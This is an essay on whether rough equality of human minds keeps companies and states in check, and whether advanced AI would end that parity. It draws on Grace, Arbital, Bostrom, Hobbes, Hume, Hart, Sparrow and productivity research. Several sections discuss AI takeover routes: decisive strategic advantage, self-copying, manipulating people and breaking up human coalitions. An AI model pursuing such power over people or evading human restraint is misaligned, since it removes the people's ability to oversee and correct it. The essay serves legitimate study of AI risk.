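# Does rough equality between human minds keep organisations in check, and would advanced AI end it?

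## What is the argument from similar minds?

Companies and governments do things that no single person can, as when Boeing designs airliners or the United States maintains a nuclear arsenal. Yet none has ever taken control of the whole world, and rivals, courts, voters and employees regularly frustrate even the largest. One explanation is that organisations are made up of humans, who think at about the same speed and differ in ability only within limits, and that each extra person adds less than the one before. On this view, a powerful organisation still faces others that can work out what it is doing and respond in time.

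The explanation matters to people who study artificial intelligence (AI) because a machine might not share these limits. In this explanation, *rough parity* means that no actor is so far ahead that the others, alone or together, cannot resist it. A *check* is anything that stops an actor from getting its way over others, such as a rival, a law or a refusal by its own staff.

### The corporation objection

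The argument is easiest to understand as an answer to an objection. The usual case for expecting catastrophe from AI runs roughly as follows. Developers will build systems that pursue goals and are more capable than any human. Those goals will be bad for people, because nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goals they intend. The systems will be able to take control of the future from humans, either quickly, through some overwhelming technology, or gradually, by gathering money and influence.

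Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out the case that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, and looks for gaps in it. One of its objections is that the argument works about as well for companies. Grace restates the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". In this version, companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable, and their goals differ from humanity's. A company that cared only about revenue might behave usefully for years, then pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harmed everyone once it had the influence to do so. A company also has far more intelligence to draw on than a person, so companies should be expected to gain power. A couple of the supporting points don't carry over, since corporations aren't produced by machine learning, but Grace thinks the argument doesn't need them.

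It should then follow that corporations will probably destroy humanity or take away its future, which hardly anyone believes. Companies cause real trouble, but other people and organised groups mostly contain it.

If an argument proves something false, one of its steps is wrong, and the difficulty is finding which one. Grace mentions that the argument might fail for corporations because they consist of humans, who can restrain them somewhat, or because they aren't smart enough or coherent enough. But she says anyone who relies on one of these reasons has to add it to the original argument, so that the argument applies to AI but not to corporations. The argument from similar minds is an attempt to do this.

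The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers made the comparison a decade before Grace. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), he argued that corporations already fit a leading AI textbook's definition of an intelligent agent, and he put governments, unions and churches in the same "genus". Apple and its founder Steve Jobs must have been separate agents, since Apple fired him in 1985. But Kuipers drew a different conclusion from Grace's, because he thought the risk of robots taking over was very small and worried about the corporations that already exist. He feared that companies would subjugate people, somewhat as people do dairy cows, rather than wipe them out.

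### The reply, in five premises

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the fullest reply to this kind of comparison. Arbital was a website for explaining technical ideas, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, set out much of his thinking.

On this account, how clever a company is depends on the task. Some tasks are parallelisable, meaning that people can split them into parts and work on the parts at the same time. Designing an airliner is one example, and Boeing's best design would be far better than any one of its engineers could produce alone. Other tasks are hard to split. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play the board game Go in 2010, it could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would not have played much above that person's level and would have lost to the world champion.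 Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player alive, once won a game against a crowd of opponents who cooperated over the internet.

Arbital treats corporate strategy as more like Go than airliner design, because it is harder to divide among many people. Companies often act less shrewdly than their smartest employee, and outsiders can often see a better plan than the one the company is following. This is a judgement with no data behind it, but much of the argument depends on it. If strategy could be divided as easily as engineering, the biggest company could outplan everyone else simply by hiring.

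The reply to Grace is that a company operates among other companies of equal size, larger alliances, governments, trading partners and an opinionated public, all made up of people who think as fast as the company's own people and are at least as clever. Individuals also face much of the pressure. A chief executive can go to prison whatever the effect on earnings, and employees who took the legal risk of murdering a rival's chief executive would not get most of the benefit even if they succeeded.

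Arbital does not number its steps, but the reasoning comes to something like this:

1. Human abilities lie in a narrow band. Some people are much better than others at particular things, but nobody thinks a thousand times faster than everybody else.
2. Adding people brings diminishing returns. Some work will not divide, and a team that picks the best of its members' ideas gains less from each new member.
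3. So no organisation pulls far ahead of the others in thinking.
4. This is why organisations can check one another. Rivals can foresee, match or outvote whatever any one of them tries.
5. An advanced AI could break premise 1, by thinking far better or faster than people do, or premise 2, by adding thinking power without the usual losses.

The idea behind premise 4 has a longer history in political and legal philosophy. H. L. A. Hart used the "approximate equality" of people to help explain why law exists.

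Premise 3 does not quite follow from the first two, because an organisation might know something that the others don't. Arbital allows for this when it says that companies cannot strongly surprise outsiders unless they employ researchers who know secrets of their field. So the argument also relies on diffusion, the spread of knowledge, people and technology from leaders to followers, which depends on economies and laws as much as on brains.

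The move from 3 to 4 assumes that thinking is a large part of power, which Grace doubts. Money, allies, reputation and legal standing help too, and she sees no reason to assume that an advantage in intelligence eventually beats an advantage in the others. She points out that elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. She also rejects premise 1, in roughly the form given here, because the gap between mediocre and top human performance is often large.

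### What a machine might have that a company lacks

Premise 5 covers several different possibilities, which are usually sorted using terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). The usual illustration is the difference between humans and other animals, since no number of chimpanzees could produce a proof in algebra, however long they had.

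A large company comes closest to the collective form. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists some of the ways in which groups get ahead of their members, for instance that an average of many people's estimates tends to beat any one person's, because random errors cancel. But Bostrom kept the term for systems far more powerful than any existing human group, as AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, points out. A company can design every part of a smartphone at once or sell coffee in thousands of places simultaneously. It cannot write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires. Nor, probably, would ten thousand average physicists have found general relativity where Einstein did. (Nobody has run that experiment. It shows what "quality" means, and the "probably" is doing honest work.)

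Companies may even be slower than the people in them. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes on Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target. An employee can react as fast as any person could, but the organisation does no extra thinking at that point. It did its thinking earlier, over months or years, when it decided on procedures and put an employee there.

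Arbital's list of differences between companies and a hostile AI matches this argument fairly well. Some of the differences concern speed and quality. An AI could think faster in serial time, finishing each step sooner rather than just running more steps at once, and it could act before people or companies had time to react. It could improve its own algorithms, whereas a company cannot alter the brains of its staff. A company's attempts to reform itself also tend to end in bureaucracy. An AI might use tactics no human has imagined. Any of these would put a system outside the narrow band of premise 1.

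Other differences concern scale. A company that wants more thinking hires more people, who have to communicate in words. An AI could instead enlarge a single mind, whose parts would exchange far more information than speech allows. It could also run more copies of itself as computing power became available, all cooperating perfectly. These differences are relevant to premise 2, and they could matter even if each copy were no cleverer than a good engineer.

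The rest of the list is about consequences and motives. If one AI project is two months ahead of the next, very fast thinking could turn that into an enormous lead. A system that far ahead might make up for having few material resources, say by inventing new biology or manipulating people with superhuman skill. The imagined AI, a "paperclip maximizer" that wants only to turn matter into paperclips, is also willing to kill everyone, while even a tobacco company employs people who would balk at that. This last difference explains why such a machine would do harm but doesn't show that it could, so it breaks neither premise.

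All of these are properties of an imagined machine. Arbital mostly describes them with "can" and "potentially", and gives no sizes for the advantages apart from a remark that fast thinking might magnify a lead by many orders of magnitude. Grace argues that the sizes matter. A hundred thousand people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project, and the arrival of John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary ability, did not drastically shorten it. A machine somewhat smarter than a person should therefore not be expected to match what a large organisation does, let alone a society, so a small breach of premise 1 would change little. She thinks all the AI systems in the world probably could not take over if they added up to slightly more than one von Neumann, but probably could if they added up to a million human civilisations.

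Companies can also get past the limits of their employees by building machines, which complicates the contrast. Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but *Superintelligence 5* reports his view that each could eventually lead to the others. As a small example, Google's DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016 by building a program, AlphaGo, rather than by pooling employees. So premises 1 and 2 limit what a company can do with people, but not what it can build.

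### Decisive strategic advantage

For parity to end altogether, an actor would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines this as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Whether a technology provides that advantage depends on the circumstances. One that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for the purpose today, because everyone else's technology has advanced too. The definition also requires more than the power to destroy, since several governments could do terrible damage to the world but none of them could rule it.

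The advantage might lead to a *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. An actor could have the advantage without going on to create a singleton.

Being far ahead in thinking, as in premise 5, is different again, and how large a lead would be decisive is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) say in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* that a superintelligence would crush humanity as easily as chess programs crush the best human players. The comparison shows how large a quality gap can get, but chess gives both sides the same pieces. In a real conflict, people would begin with nearly all the factories, weapons, bank accounts and legal rights, and the outcome would depend on how quickly a superintelligence could use its better thinking to gain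 those things or make them irrelevant. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and that seems right.

### Explaining parity is not the same as needing similarity

Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, it doesn't follow that parity would end if minds stopped being similar.

Similarity between minds could explain why organisations stay in rough parity without being necessary for it. Other checks, such as law, ownership, the need for physical resources or the refusal of staff, might also be enough. In that case, an AI could make premise 1 false and parity would survive. To get from "similarity explains parity" to "advanced AI would end parity", the argument needs a sixth premise, that the other checks would not be enough without similarity.

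History is not much help in testing the sixth premise, because every company, church and empire so far has consisted of human beings with similar minds and has also faced some mixture of the other checks. The record therefore fits the theory that similarity keeps organisations in check, the theory that the other checks do, and the theory that both are needed.

Some of the checks in Arbital's own account don't depend on people being equally clever. A chief executive's fear of prison and employees' refusal to help wipe out humanity are checks because a company consists of people with their own lives and interests. If obedient AI workers of ordinary human ability replaced those people, these checks would disappear, even though every mind involved would still be within the narrow band of human ability. Checks could also survive if an AI were much cleverer than people, just as a bank can refuse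 a loan to someone cleverer than its staff. Grace notes that an AI might be brilliant and still have no property, no vote, no wages and nobody's trust.

Still, the sixth premise has some support, because the other checks may depend on similarity between minds more than they appear to. Courts can punish only what investigators can detect and understand, and staff can refuse only orders whose purpose they can see. The bank's refusal works only as long as the genius cannot persuade the manager, forge the papers or find another bank. If one mind gets far enough ahead of the others, several checks could weaken together, and counting them as separate safeguards would overstate how many there are. Nobody has established how far ahead that is, and it probably differs from check to check.

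### Are companies the right test?

One reply to Grace accepts her method but objects to her use of companies as the example, because they are not the most powerful human organisations. The governments of the United States and China are far larger than any firm. If the worst AI risks will come from the most capable systems, the fair comparison is with the most capable organisations.

The record looks much worse on that comparison. Governments have built nuclear stockpiles that could cause a far larger disaster than any company has caused, and they seem to have come close to using them more than once. Some have seized enormous power and brought catastrophe on their own people. Governments also restrain companies, and would never let one keep a nuclear arsenal, so companies may have stayed in check mainly because governments are stronger. Kuipers, however, describes the largest corporations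 as negotiating with sovereign states as peers, weaker than a few of them and stronger than most. But even the strongest states have never governed everyone, and none has lasted for ever.

States are therefore a harder and better test of the argument from similar minds than companies are. A company that breaks the rules can expect a court to act against it, and the court's power does not come from thinking as well as the company does. The strongest states have no such authority above them, so their rivals have to provide most of the restraint. If similarity between minds keeps any organisation in check, it should restrain these states. But nuclear weapons are another possible explanation, because a state with a few hundred warheads can deter a much larger one even if it is less clever.

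## Where does the idea come from that equality restrains power?

The argument from similar minds is a recent version of an old idea. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers have used the rough equality of human beings to explain why nobody rules alone, why people need laws and why they owe one another justice. But they were mostly writing about individuals rather than firms or states, so their arguments support premise 4, that organisations can check one another, less directly than they seem to.

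### The power to hurt

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes accepted that some people are plainly stronger than others. He thought the difference mattered little, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. In this sense, two people are equal if each can kill the other.

Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in strength. He set aside science, by which he meant skill in reasoning from general rules, because very few people have it. He argued that prudence is just experience, and that people who spend equal time on the same things gain equal experience of them. He added that almost everyone is satisfied with their own share of wisdom, and that there is ordinarily no better sign of an equal distribution. Both arguments are weak. Leaving out science is also a large exception,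 because science is the kind of thinking that produces weapons.

Hobbes thought equality led to conflict. People of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Someone who plants crops on good land can expect others to join forces and take it, and the new owners then face the same danger. The most reasonable defence is to strike first and master as many people as possible. Equality therefore stops anyone from dominating the others for good, but it also gives everyone a reason to try. Hobbes proposed ending this equality by having people hand their power to a single ruler or assembly, strong enough to frighten them all into keeping the peace.

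A century later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, that justice exists only because it is useful. Justice, for him, was largely a matter of property and promises. It would have no point if goods were unlimited or everyone were perfectly generous, and it gives way to self-preservation after a shipwreck or in a famine. Hume thought justice also depends on equality. He imagined a species living among humans that could reason, but was so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its anger. People ought to treat these creatures gently, he thought, but would not owe them justice. The creatures could own nothing except by human permission, and human kindness would be the only check on what people did to them.

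Hume imagined humans as the stronger side, but a far more capable AI would make them the weaker one. The creatures in his example can reason, but this doesn't protect them because they have no way to punish mistreatment. A less intelligent group might therefore keep its protection if it could still withhold or damage something the stronger side needed.

By Hume's own evidence, kindness is a poor substitute for justice. He says that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians tempted them to imagine that their relation to Indians was the same as people's relation to animals. They abandoned justice and even humanity, which was supposed to restrain people where justice did not apply.

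### What law needs

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart turned the idea into a claim about law. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he listed five plain facts about people. They are vulnerable to attack, roughly equal, only somewhat altruistic, short of resources, and limited in understanding and willpower. Each fact gives people who want to survive a reason to have certain rules.

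Hart used "approximate equality" to mean that nobody is so much more powerful than others that he could, without co-operation, dominate them for more than a short time. Even the strongest person has to sleep. Unlike Hobbes, Hart thought that people differed more in intellect than in strength or agility, but his claim requires only that the differences are too small to let one person rule alone. This is a weaker claim than premise 1. Evidence that some people are far cleverer than others would count against premise 1 without refuting Hart.

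He also stressed that some people could have been immensely stronger than the rest and better able to do without sleep. Such people would have had much to gain from aggression and little from compromise. Software already does without sleep.

Hart's explanation of punishment depends on the same fact. Most people can see that everyone benefits from rules against violence and theft, and they would obey them voluntarily. But some would cheat, and obeying would be foolish if nobody stopped the cheats, so the law needs a way to punish them. Punishment works because the people who support the law are normally stronger than any likely combination of wrongdoers. If some individuals were vastly more powerful than others, the wrongdoers might be stronger than the law's supporters. Attempts to punish them would then fail, and might be as dangerous as the crimes.

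In that case, Hart thought, the weak would have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get. Because resources are scarce, he expected several rival centres of power, each gathered around its own "strong man", rather than a single ruler. The risk of defeat, he thought, would keep an uneasy peace between them. Ordinary people could lose the protection of law while the strongest actors still checked one another.

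*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, returns to Hart's problem by asking whether human law would remain sovereign over machines that could reason, plan and act at speeds and scales far beyond human ability. Hart's account suggests that how clever a machine is compared with a judge matters less than how strong it and anyone on its side are compared with everyone who would help enforce the law against it.

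The American philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, made rough equality one of the "circumstances of justice", the normal conditions under which people both can and must co-operate. He wrote that people are roughly similar in body and mind, or at least comparable enough that nobody can dominate the rest, and that others can block anyone's plans by uniting. He said his account added nothing essential to Hume's, and he also cited Hart.

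Rawls's phrase "at any rate" means that people need not be similar, so long as none of them can dominate the others. He does not rely heavily on either condition, and he mentions only conflicting claims and moderate scarcity when he sums up the circumstances of justice. He was describing when people need principles of justice, not explaining why the powerful hold back. He also rejected the idea that people should get whatever they can win through their power to threaten others.

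### Individuals and coalitions

Hart's words "without co-operation" matter because a person with enough helpers can dominate others, as dictators do. The main restraint on the strongest person is therefore the coalition that the others can form, which does not require any one of them to be nearly as strong.

Suppose one person is ten times as strong as anyone else, and strengths add up. This person would defeat any single opponent, or even a thousand who attacked one at a time, given a rest between fights. But eleven people attacking together would win. The outcome depends on whether they can agree to attack and do it at the same time.

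Hobbes wrote that no fixed number of allies makes people safe, because the number they need depends on the enemy they fear. They have enough when the enemy's advantage is no longer so obvious that it tempts him to attack. But even a huge crowd gives no protection if its members all follow their own judgement, and "a very few that agree together" can easily subdue it. Hobbes thought people need a common power over them because they compete for honour, think they could govern better than whoever is in charge, and can use words to make evil look good. He thought bees and ants co-operate without a ruler because what is good for each of them is also good for the group.

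Hart similarly argued that a ruling group can permanently oppress another group, even a larger one, if it has the weapons and discipline and its victims cannot organise. His examples were slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa. Individual slaves were as equal to their masters as people ever are to one another, but this did not protect them. So rough equality between persons does not guarantee successful resistance, and the example of the person who is ten times as strong shows that resistance can succeed despite a large inequality.

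Rough equality makes the powerful depend on helpers. In another chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that the greatest human power is "compounded of the powers of most men", who agree to let one person or body use it. Sandra Field argues in *Hobbes and the Question of Power* that he first treated an individual's power as a matter of natural faculties, but came to see even that power as partly created by society. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes counts riches, reputation and friends as power, and a person can lose all of them.

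Coalitions of the strong can also split. Hume thought that men, if they stayed united, had enough force in every country to deny women property and keep them in something like slavery. But he said that women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" by winning men over, and so to share in the rights of society. (He put this down to their charm, and he was too optimistic about how often it worked.)

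This suggests another way similarity could keep organisations in check. In Premise 4, organisations restrain one another because none can think far better than its rivals. But if no leader can do everything alone, every firm and state also faces restraint from within, from the people whose work it needs. Hart warned that a centralised government might oppress people "with whose support it can dispense". Obedient machines could let a ruler do without far more of that support.

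People can also combine their strength more easily than their intelligence. A large crowd played Kasparov at chess over the internet and lost. A coalition facing a much cleverer opponent might therefore have to rely on its numbers, weapons or control of resources.

Even those might not be enough if the opponent could prevent the coalition from forming. Hobbes's weak man succeeds by stealth only if the strong man fails to see the attack coming, and by alliance only if the strong man cannot bribe, frighten or persuade his allies. Someone with much better judgement might foresee the attack and break up the alliance. Hume credited women with the second tactic, but here it would be used against the weak. A large enough quality gap could thus weaken coalitions as well as individuals.

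### States were never equal

Hart used international relations as an example of what happens without approximate equality. States have differed enormously in strength for centuries, he wrote, and this has made organised punishment between them impossible and confined international law to matters that do not touch their "vital" interests. He left open whether atomic weapons would correct the imbalance once every state could have them.

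Hart's view that states are unequal is a serious problem for anyone who cites him in support of the argument from similar minds. Small states have survived beside far larger ones, and no state has conquered all the others. If states are as unequal as Hart says, equality cannot explain either fact.

One possible reply is that Hart was describing strength, whereas premise 3 is about thinking. A small country's diplomats may be as clever as a large country's, even if its army is a hundredth of the size. That could help the small country see threats coming and find allies. But this reply defends premise 3 by weakening premise 4, because equal thinking then protects a weak state only if something else, such as an ally or a weapon, gives it the strength to resist.

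International law may also be weak for reasons other than inequality. Anthony Lesser (2014), in *H.L.A. Hart on International Law*, agrees that international law can be enforced against weak, defeated or unpopular countries but hardly at all against strong ones. He emphasises that the world has no legislature and no permanent, neutral authority that can settle every dispute and decide the penalty. Lesser also thinks Hart was wrong to say that international law lacks rules for making, changing and applying other rules. Such rules exist, though they are not always clear or effective. For example, states agree on which documents govern the use of force at sea.

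The two explanations are hard to separate, because a world court could punish the strongest state only if someone could make that state obey, and great inequality makes such a force hard to assemble. But on Lesser's account, law between unequal parties could still become stronger if they built better institutions.

Hobbes expected neither law nor trust between rulers. He compared kings, with their forts, guns and spies, to gladiators who stand with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. He thought this caused less misery than a war between individuals, because it protected the work of each king's subjects. In this picture the kings restrain one another through fear, and they do not need to be evenly matched as long as even the strongest would lose too much by attacking.

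### Predictions that rough equality will end

Bill Hibbard applied the idea to AI in a short conference abstract, *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence* (2011). He says that humans now have roughly the same intelligence, since they share the same everyday skills and an English speaker can learn French, but he expects AI and human enhancement to end this. He argues that if money can buy bigger brains and greater intelligence brings more money, the gaps between people will keep widening. Eventually, he predicts, the most intelligent will speak languages that others can never learn, and most people will have no part in decisions about society.

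His evidence for present equality is weak. Nearly everyone can learn a language, which shows that humans share a minimum level of ability, but we can infer little from it about how far the best strategists or scientists are ahead of everyone else.

The feedback loop between wealth and intelligence does not guarantee a growing gap either. One person might start with sixteen times another's wealth, but the extra intelligence this buys might lead to only four times the wealth in the next round. If the pattern continues, the lead then shrinks to two, and the gap gradually closes. If a fourfold lead in wealth instead leads to a sixteenfold lead in the next round, the gap grows explosively. Hibbard gives no reason to expect the second pattern rather than the first. Hobbes assumed something like the second pattern when he compared power to a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes.

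Hibbard's main fear also differs from Arbital's fear of a machine that pursues its own goals. He thinks the greatest threat is that superior intelligence will team up with corruptible people. He expects there to be political will to stop AI from taking control over all humans, but thinks politics will probably favour giving AI to the wealthy and powerful. If he is right, a machine that obeyed its owners perfectly would only strengthen this alliance.

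*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that rough equality could end without any increase in intelligence. It discusses Rawls's circumstances of justice and traces rough equality of power to the human body. People are vulnerable and mortal, remain more or less the same person over time, and cannot be in two places at once. An AI system with only broadly human-level abilities could persist indefinitely and easily split into many agents, limited in number only by the available computing power.

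This strengthens the case for looking at coalitions, because a system that can copy itself can supply its own allies. But the copies run on computers, which need electricity, buildings and chips. As long as people control these, they have power over the system, much as Hobbes's weak man had power over a strong man who needed to sleep.

### Equality as something people grant

On another reading, Hobbes thought people must recognise one another as equals even though they are not. Otherwise they would fight endlessly over who was superior and what the superior deserved. Mathias Risse (2020) describes this reading in *Dangerous Science*, a paper on whether genetics or AI might undermine philosophical ideas about equality. He cites Hobbes's earlier *Elements of Law*, where Hobbes says that people "ought to admit" equality among themselves and calls a refusal to do so pride.

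The passage in *Leviathan* about the weakest killing the strongest reads more like a statement of fact, so this interpretation does not fit everything Hobbes wrote. But it would explain why he accepted such weak evidence that minds are equal, since he would not need good evidence if the purpose of equality is to keep the peace.

On this reading, equality could survive the discovery that some people or machines are much more intelligent, because they could still agree to treat everyone else as equals. But Hobbes's reason for agreeing is that the alternative is endless conflict, and that is a weak reason for someone who could win quickly and safely. So the strong have a selfish reason to grant equality only while others can still hurt them. After that, equality would depend on their goodwill or on commitments they could not escape.

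Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that an AI's goodwill would not be enough. He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who said in 1970 that if humans were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many people who worry about AI try to make sure it will be friendly, but Sparrow replies that humans would still be pets even if their owner were kind.

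He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination. On this account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take the other's interests into account, even if it never interferes. A benevolent dictator still dominates people, because they can do as they like only for as long as the dictator allows it. Pettit's test of this freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. This requires a kind of equality, but not equal wealth or ability.

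Sparrow considers whether a friendly AI could simply carry out what people decided after discussing it among themselves. He accepts that AI can be a useful tool for this, but says a government is compatible with freedom only if citizens can do more than argue with it. Their ultimate check on its power is their collective capacity to overthrow it. A superintelligent AI that could defeat every attempt to limit it would leave people with no such check.

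Sparrow says that people would be unfree even if an AI's makers guaranteed that it would never want to harm anyone, because the AI could still harm people if it wanted to. In his view, only a machine incapable of wanting to act against human interests would preserve human freedom. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with this limit would count as a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also be risky, since its idea of human interests might come to differ from people's own.

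Much therefore depends on the difference between a machine that will never want to do harm and one that never can, and it is unclear how firm that difference is. If the guarantee were perfect, some would say that people had lost nothing that mattered. Sparrow rejects that response, which he associates with "negative liberty", the view that people are free as long as nobody actually prevents them from doing what they want. His argument also assumes that a superintelligence could overcome every human restraint, which he himself calls an "article of faith" among people who write about the subject. If people could still reliably overrule the machine or shut it down, it would not be their master in his sense, however much cleverer it was.

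## How alike are human minds, and what do the differences buy?

Premise 1 of the argument from similar minds is that human abilities lie in a narrow band. Hobbes, Hume and Rawls based similar claims mostly on everyday experience. Psychologists and economists have since measured how much people differ in what they produce and earn. Evidence that some people are enormously better than others at important kinds of work would cast doubt on premise 1. If the cleverest people rarely end up with much power, that would weaken the argument's step from thinking to power, however wide the band is.

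### Why IQ cannot say how many times cleverer someone is

IQ only ranks people; it doesn't measure how far apart their abilities are. A test publisher gives the test to a large sample, works out what share of the sample scored below each raw score, and converts that share into a number. By convention the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the average, is 15. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average and scores higher than about 98% of people.

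An IQ of 130 doesn't mean that someone is 30% cleverer than average. If the test's publisher had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would have scored 700 and the difference would have looked like 40%. Ratios make sense only on a scale whose zero means "none", like money or weight, and an IQ of zero is only a point six and two-thirds standard deviations below the average. People who argue online that humans barely differ sometimes make the same mistake when they say that a genius with an IQ of 160 is only 1.6 times as clever as an ordinary person.

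The bell shape of the IQ curve isn't evidence of how alike human minds are either, because test publishers space out the scores to form a normal distribution. This is the symmetrical curve in which most people are near the average and very few are far from it. About two-thirds of IQs would fall between 85 and 115 even if geniuses were a thousand times better at thinking than everyone else.

### How much more do some people produce?

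Output has a true zero, so ratios between people are meaningful. A typist who types 90 words a minute produces three times as much text as one who types 30, whatever the unit.

*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) measured how much output varies between workers in the same job. After correcting for measurement error and for employers having already weeded out some of the weakest workers, the standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in the most complex ones. It was considerably higher in sales.

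A worker one standard deviation above average in a simple job therefore produces about 1.5 times as much as a worker one standard deviation below. The ratio is about 1.9 in a medium-complexity job, such as cooking, and about 2.8 in a complex one, such as medicine or law. These figures fit premise 1 quite well, because a good worker produces as much as two or three poor ones, and a rival can make up that difference by hiring.

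The calculation becomes unreliable further from the average. A worker two standard deviations below average in a complex job would produce 4% of normal output, so a worker two standard deviations above average would seem to do the work of 49 such people. The normal curve is probably wrong here, and Hunter and colleagues reported that output in complex jobs does not appear to follow one. The argument depends most on complex jobs such as strategy, science and government, and the evidence is least clear for these.

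In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), O'Boyle and Aguinis collected results for 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They compared each of 198 samples with a normal curve and with a Pareto curve, in which most people are below average and a few are far above it. The Pareto curve fitted better in 186 samples.

The 490,185 researchers in their largest group, from 54 fields, published 943,224 articles in leading journals between January 2000 and June 2009, or about 1.9 each. The top 1% produced 10% of the total. Under a normal curve, about 35 of the 25,006 agriculture researchers would have published ten or more articles, but 460 did. Similarly, at most 13 of the 8,976 people who had ever sat in the US House of Representatives would have served more than 13 terms, but 173 did.

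This looks bad for premise 1, but it is doubtful how well it measures minds. How many terms politicians serve depends on how safe their seats are as well as how good they are at politics. The researchers in the sample had all published at least one article in a leading journal, so the count leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Most of those included had published only one or a few, which makes a lopsided curve likely. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) argued in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme results may come from the measures O'Boyle and Aguinis chose, and listed seven conditions a measure must meet before it can be used to infer how job performance varies.

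A lopsided curve can also fit the data better than a normal curve and still be the wrong one. Daniel and Todd reviewed this literature in *How much does performance differ between people?* and had low confidence in claims about which kind of lopsided curve applies to which job. They preferred to measure the share of the total that comes from the top 1%, which varies greatly between fields. Among scientists with long careers, the most prolific 1% write 4% of the papers and the most cited 1% get about 7% of the citations. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than four-fifths of the total value. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, summarised the review in *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) and put the share of the top 10% in the lopsided fields at anywhere between a third and almost everything.

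For simpler jobs, Daniel and Todd estimate that the top 1% of workers produce 3 to 3.7% of the total, which they call not very different from the 4% for scientific papers. Their figures appear to be exactly double the correct values. On a normal curve, the top 1% are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. With standard deviations of 19% and 32% of the mean, they would produce about 1.5% and 1.9% of the total. The review warns readers to check its numbers before relying heavily on them. With the corrected figures, a top scientist stands out from colleagues about twice as much as a top cook does.

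Large differences in output don't require equally large differences in ability. Suppose publishing a paper means doing eight things well, such as choosing the problem, raising the money and writing up the result, and the effects multiply. Someone 20% better than a colleague at each would publish about 4.3 times as much. Early success also attracts money, collaborators and attention, which bring more success. The most unequal outcomes, such as those of start-ups and bestsellers, probably reflect how markets work more than differences in ability.

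But the differences aren't all luck, because they are partly predictable. Daniel and Todd report that past citations predict future citations and prizes, and that scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, predict later success in mathematics.

The shape of the curve also matters for premise 3, that no organisation pulls far ahead of the others in thinking. If two firms each pick 10,000 people at random for complex jobs, and output has a standard deviation of 48% with no extreme outliers, the firms' average output per person will typically differ by less than 1%. If instead a few people account for much of the output, the average depends on who employs them. Parity between firms would then depend less on people being alike than on the best people working for different firms, or on their ideas reaching other firms.

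### The village idiot and Einstein

How narrow the range of human intelligence looks also depends on the comparison. Yudkowsky has argued that people overestimate its width because they usually compare humans only with one another. He imagines a scale that includes other animals, with a mouse near one end, a chimpanzee further along, and then the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point. On that scale, an AI that reached the level of the village idiot might pass Einstein very soon afterwards.

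This view rests on the argument that all human brains have almost the same design, so the gap between the least and most intelligent people must be tiny, and AI developers will cross it very quickly. Grace (2015) describes and rejects this argument in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*.

Grace replies that two brains can share a design but differ in how well they carry it out. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds, with some barely moving because of a broken fuel tank. The slow cars already contain nearly all the design work a fast one needs, so mending one takes an afternoon. Someone building a car from scratch who has almost caught up with the slowest rocket car might conclude that hundreds of miles an hour is a few tweaks away, but their car lacks that design work, and Grace puts the equivalent improvement at two centuries.

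If much of the variation in human intelligence comes from harmful mutations, its size depends on how fast new mutations appear and how strongly natural selection removes them. People would then vary widely in intelligence even if a better brain were very hard to design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can look much like a living person's, and that AI passed the level of the dead long ago, which did not mean it was about to overtake the living. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters. Grace agreed, and said this was her point, because brains can look alike and still differ in important ways.

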